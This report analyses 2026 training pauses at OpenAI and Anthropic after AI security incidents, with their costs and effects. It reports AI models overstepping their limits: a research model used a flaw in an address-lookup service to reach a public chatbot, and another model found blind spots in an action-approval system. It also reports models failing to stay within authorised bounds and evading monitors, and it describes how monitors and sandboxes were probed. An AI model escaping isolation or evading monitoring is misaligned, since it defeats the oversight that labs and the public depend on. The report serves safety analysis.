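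| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Research that met new security rules |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Model releases |
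| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Attacks on its own defences by AI agents |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Work on later models |
| Anthropic, November | The first training stage of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

After the incident, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports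 in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that only some aspects of training stopped.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It used smaller runs to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked, then restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The main product of these weeks was a new monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the system raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

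OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work being monitored. This overhead could slow capability research more than the two-week pause did. If it applied to all capability research, a fixed stock of chips could support only 83 percent as much of that research. Research would then go about 9 percent slower by Gan's equations, or lose roughly a month over a year. The true effect is probably smaller, since the monitoring doesn't cover all research.

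OpenAI had used a narrower pause before. It describes a model built for long tasks that found blind spots in a system meant to approve the model's actions one at a time. The company stopped using the model internally, turned the incidents into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

### Anthropic's suspension in August

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks, sometimes with tools it could misuse.

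Fortune reported that about 150 product engineers were moved to security, but that move had begun in April, so it would presumably have gone ahead without the suspension. The suspension also had no visible effect on Anthropic's releases, since the company released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. However, that model could have finished most of its training before the suspension began, so its release date is weak evidence of how much research Anthropic lost.

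### Eleven days in September

An incident on 20 September soon tested OpenAI's new safeguards. A research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that when its search tool didn't help, the model found a fault in the service that looks up internet addresses and used the fault to send questions to a public chatbot.

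The monitoring system detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case soon afterwards. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it about two and a half hours later. The August work had improved OpenAI's ability to detect such behaviour more than its ability to stop it.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it gave teams of AI agents the code and settings of its research systems and told them to break out of isolated copies of those systems. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines (software that keeps a program apart from the computer it runs on) and hidden channels for communicating with each other. They did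 not find an easy way to reach the internet without alerting the monitors.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported it. The search during the pause helped defenders outside the company, although users still had to install the update.

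The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI will not resume training the model that reached the chatbot. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that frontier training no longer has access to the live internet, and models practise on stored web pages instead.

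This is the best-documented gain from any of the pauses, because OpenAI can name flaws that it found and repaired. The work also relied on strong models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its cyber models had made the company far more secure than its staff could have made it alone. But OpenAI already had these models, so it did not need a stronger one for this work.

OpenAI may not have needed to stop training to find the flaws, because agents can attack a copy of a system while the original is in use. OpenAI has now set aside compute to keep doing this alongside training. The pause did keep its most capable models out of an environment with known weaknesses while staff fixed those weaknesses. It may also have made the repairs more urgent, because training could not restart until they were done.

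Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the safeguards it had in use, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

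On 28 September, news reports said that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

OpenAI kept working on the next model after the cancellation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public may have waited only a month or so longer for a new version of Astra. The new model was better at evading monitors in some tests, which suggests that OpenAI had not solved that problem by then.

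### When the safety tests are the danger

Several of these pauses also stopped safety work. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and many safety experiments need a model that can use tools. Automated alignment researchers, for example, have to write and run code. Anthropic stopped external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities, and people need those evaluations to determine what safeguards a model requires.

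This was hard to avoid, because the incidents had happened during testing. Exempting all safety evaluations would have left the hacking exercises running in the environment that agents had escaped from. The risk depended more on what a model could access than on whether its work was safety or capability research.

OpenAI partly dealt with this by resuming safety and alignment work first. On 18 August, it was moving that work to more secure environments ahead of other work, and many jobs were still waiting. This order reduces the harm to safety research without letting it skip the security checks. It resembles the exemptions for the MERS mouse studies, except that OpenAI's researchers had to meet a higher standard rather than show that their work was urgent.

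The companies haven't said how many safety experiments they postponed. An 11-day delay matters little to a long research project, but much more to an outside tester who has three days with a model before its release, unless the company delays the release too.

### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Unlike the other pauses, Anthropic's delay in November was not a response to an incident. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

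Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Before using a major new method in training, it now checks whether the method makes models harder to monitor.

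Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 percent of its length. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

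The two estimates measure different things. Amodei compares the start of one training run with the gaps between companies. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will reach dangerous capabilities, which may take several more models. Research continues during the delay, so people can improve the methods used for both the delayed model and later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei acknowledges this in his essay, saying that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

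Six weeks can shrink for the same reason that a waiting period costs a company less than its full length. If the new model would make capability research 30 percent faster, having it six weeks late costs the company about ten days of research:

42 × (1 − 1/1.3) = 9.7 days

Some of this disappears as compute grows. In Gan's scenario, a company has eight times as much compute after 18 months and can do the same research nearly three times as fast. It could then make up the ten days lost near the start in about three and a half days. The 30 percent is an invented figure, so the result is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate partly by luck. The calculation also leaves out the staff who moved to safety, whose absence could slow capability research further.

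The result would be very different if the delayed model were the dangerous one. Its training would still start six weeks late, and better methods might recover only a little of that time. If Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet is right, he has good reason to care when this particular model arrives.

Security work for the model also gains nearly the full six weeks, because there are no weights to steal until training begins, and Anthropic can finish its restricted clusters before then. A policy meant to give the world years to solve alignment would need a much longer delay, but Anthropic can prepare for one model without slowing AI progress very much.

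Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, WPXI reports. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A single day's price has many causes, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to do serious damage.

### What competitors released

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's behaviour. Meta had released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said the company had delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns.

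Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. In November OpenAI said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

These releases show that competitors did not stop, but they don't show that OpenAI's pause made them speed up. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 mostly before the pause began. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic delayed its own training. Release dates can't show whether the pauses changed the order of the leading companies.

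Anthropic kept releasing models too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company described "costly delays" to internal and public launches but continued to update Mythos and Fable. Outsiders therefore kept seeing new models while both companies said they were slowing down.

### What would have happened without the pauses?

Outsiders can't measure how much a pause delayed a model unless they know when the company had planned to finish it. OpenAI says its security work caused great cost and delays to frontier research, but it hasn't published its original schedule, and neither has Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would normally have spent these weeks on later training stages. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably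 expose a false claim. Moving more than 100 people suggests a real change, but it doesn't show the original finish date.

The gains in safety are just as hard to attribute. A company that has just attacked someone else's systems will look for security flaws whether or not it stops training. Comparing the number of incidents before and after a pause doesn't show whether the pause improved safety either, because better monitoring finds incidents that people used to miss. The September escape could mean that the August safeguards were inadequate, or that they caught something OpenAI would once have overlooked.

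No other company can serve as a comparison either. Meta and Google had incidents too, but they have different models, staff and security. Companies also choose when to pause, usually after something has gone wrong, so any later improvement may come from the attention the incident attracted rather than the pause. A halt of a few weeks can't show how a year-long one would affect chip spending, staff losses or the rebound afterwards.

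Independent evaluators inside the companies could answer some of these questions if they could see the original schedules, compute use and the safety work that stopped. Zvi notes that they don't yet have the full access the companies promised. Anthropic could do better with its January decision. Before training starts, it could publish the standard it set in November, let evaluators check whether it has met that standard, and report how much capability research continued in the meantime.
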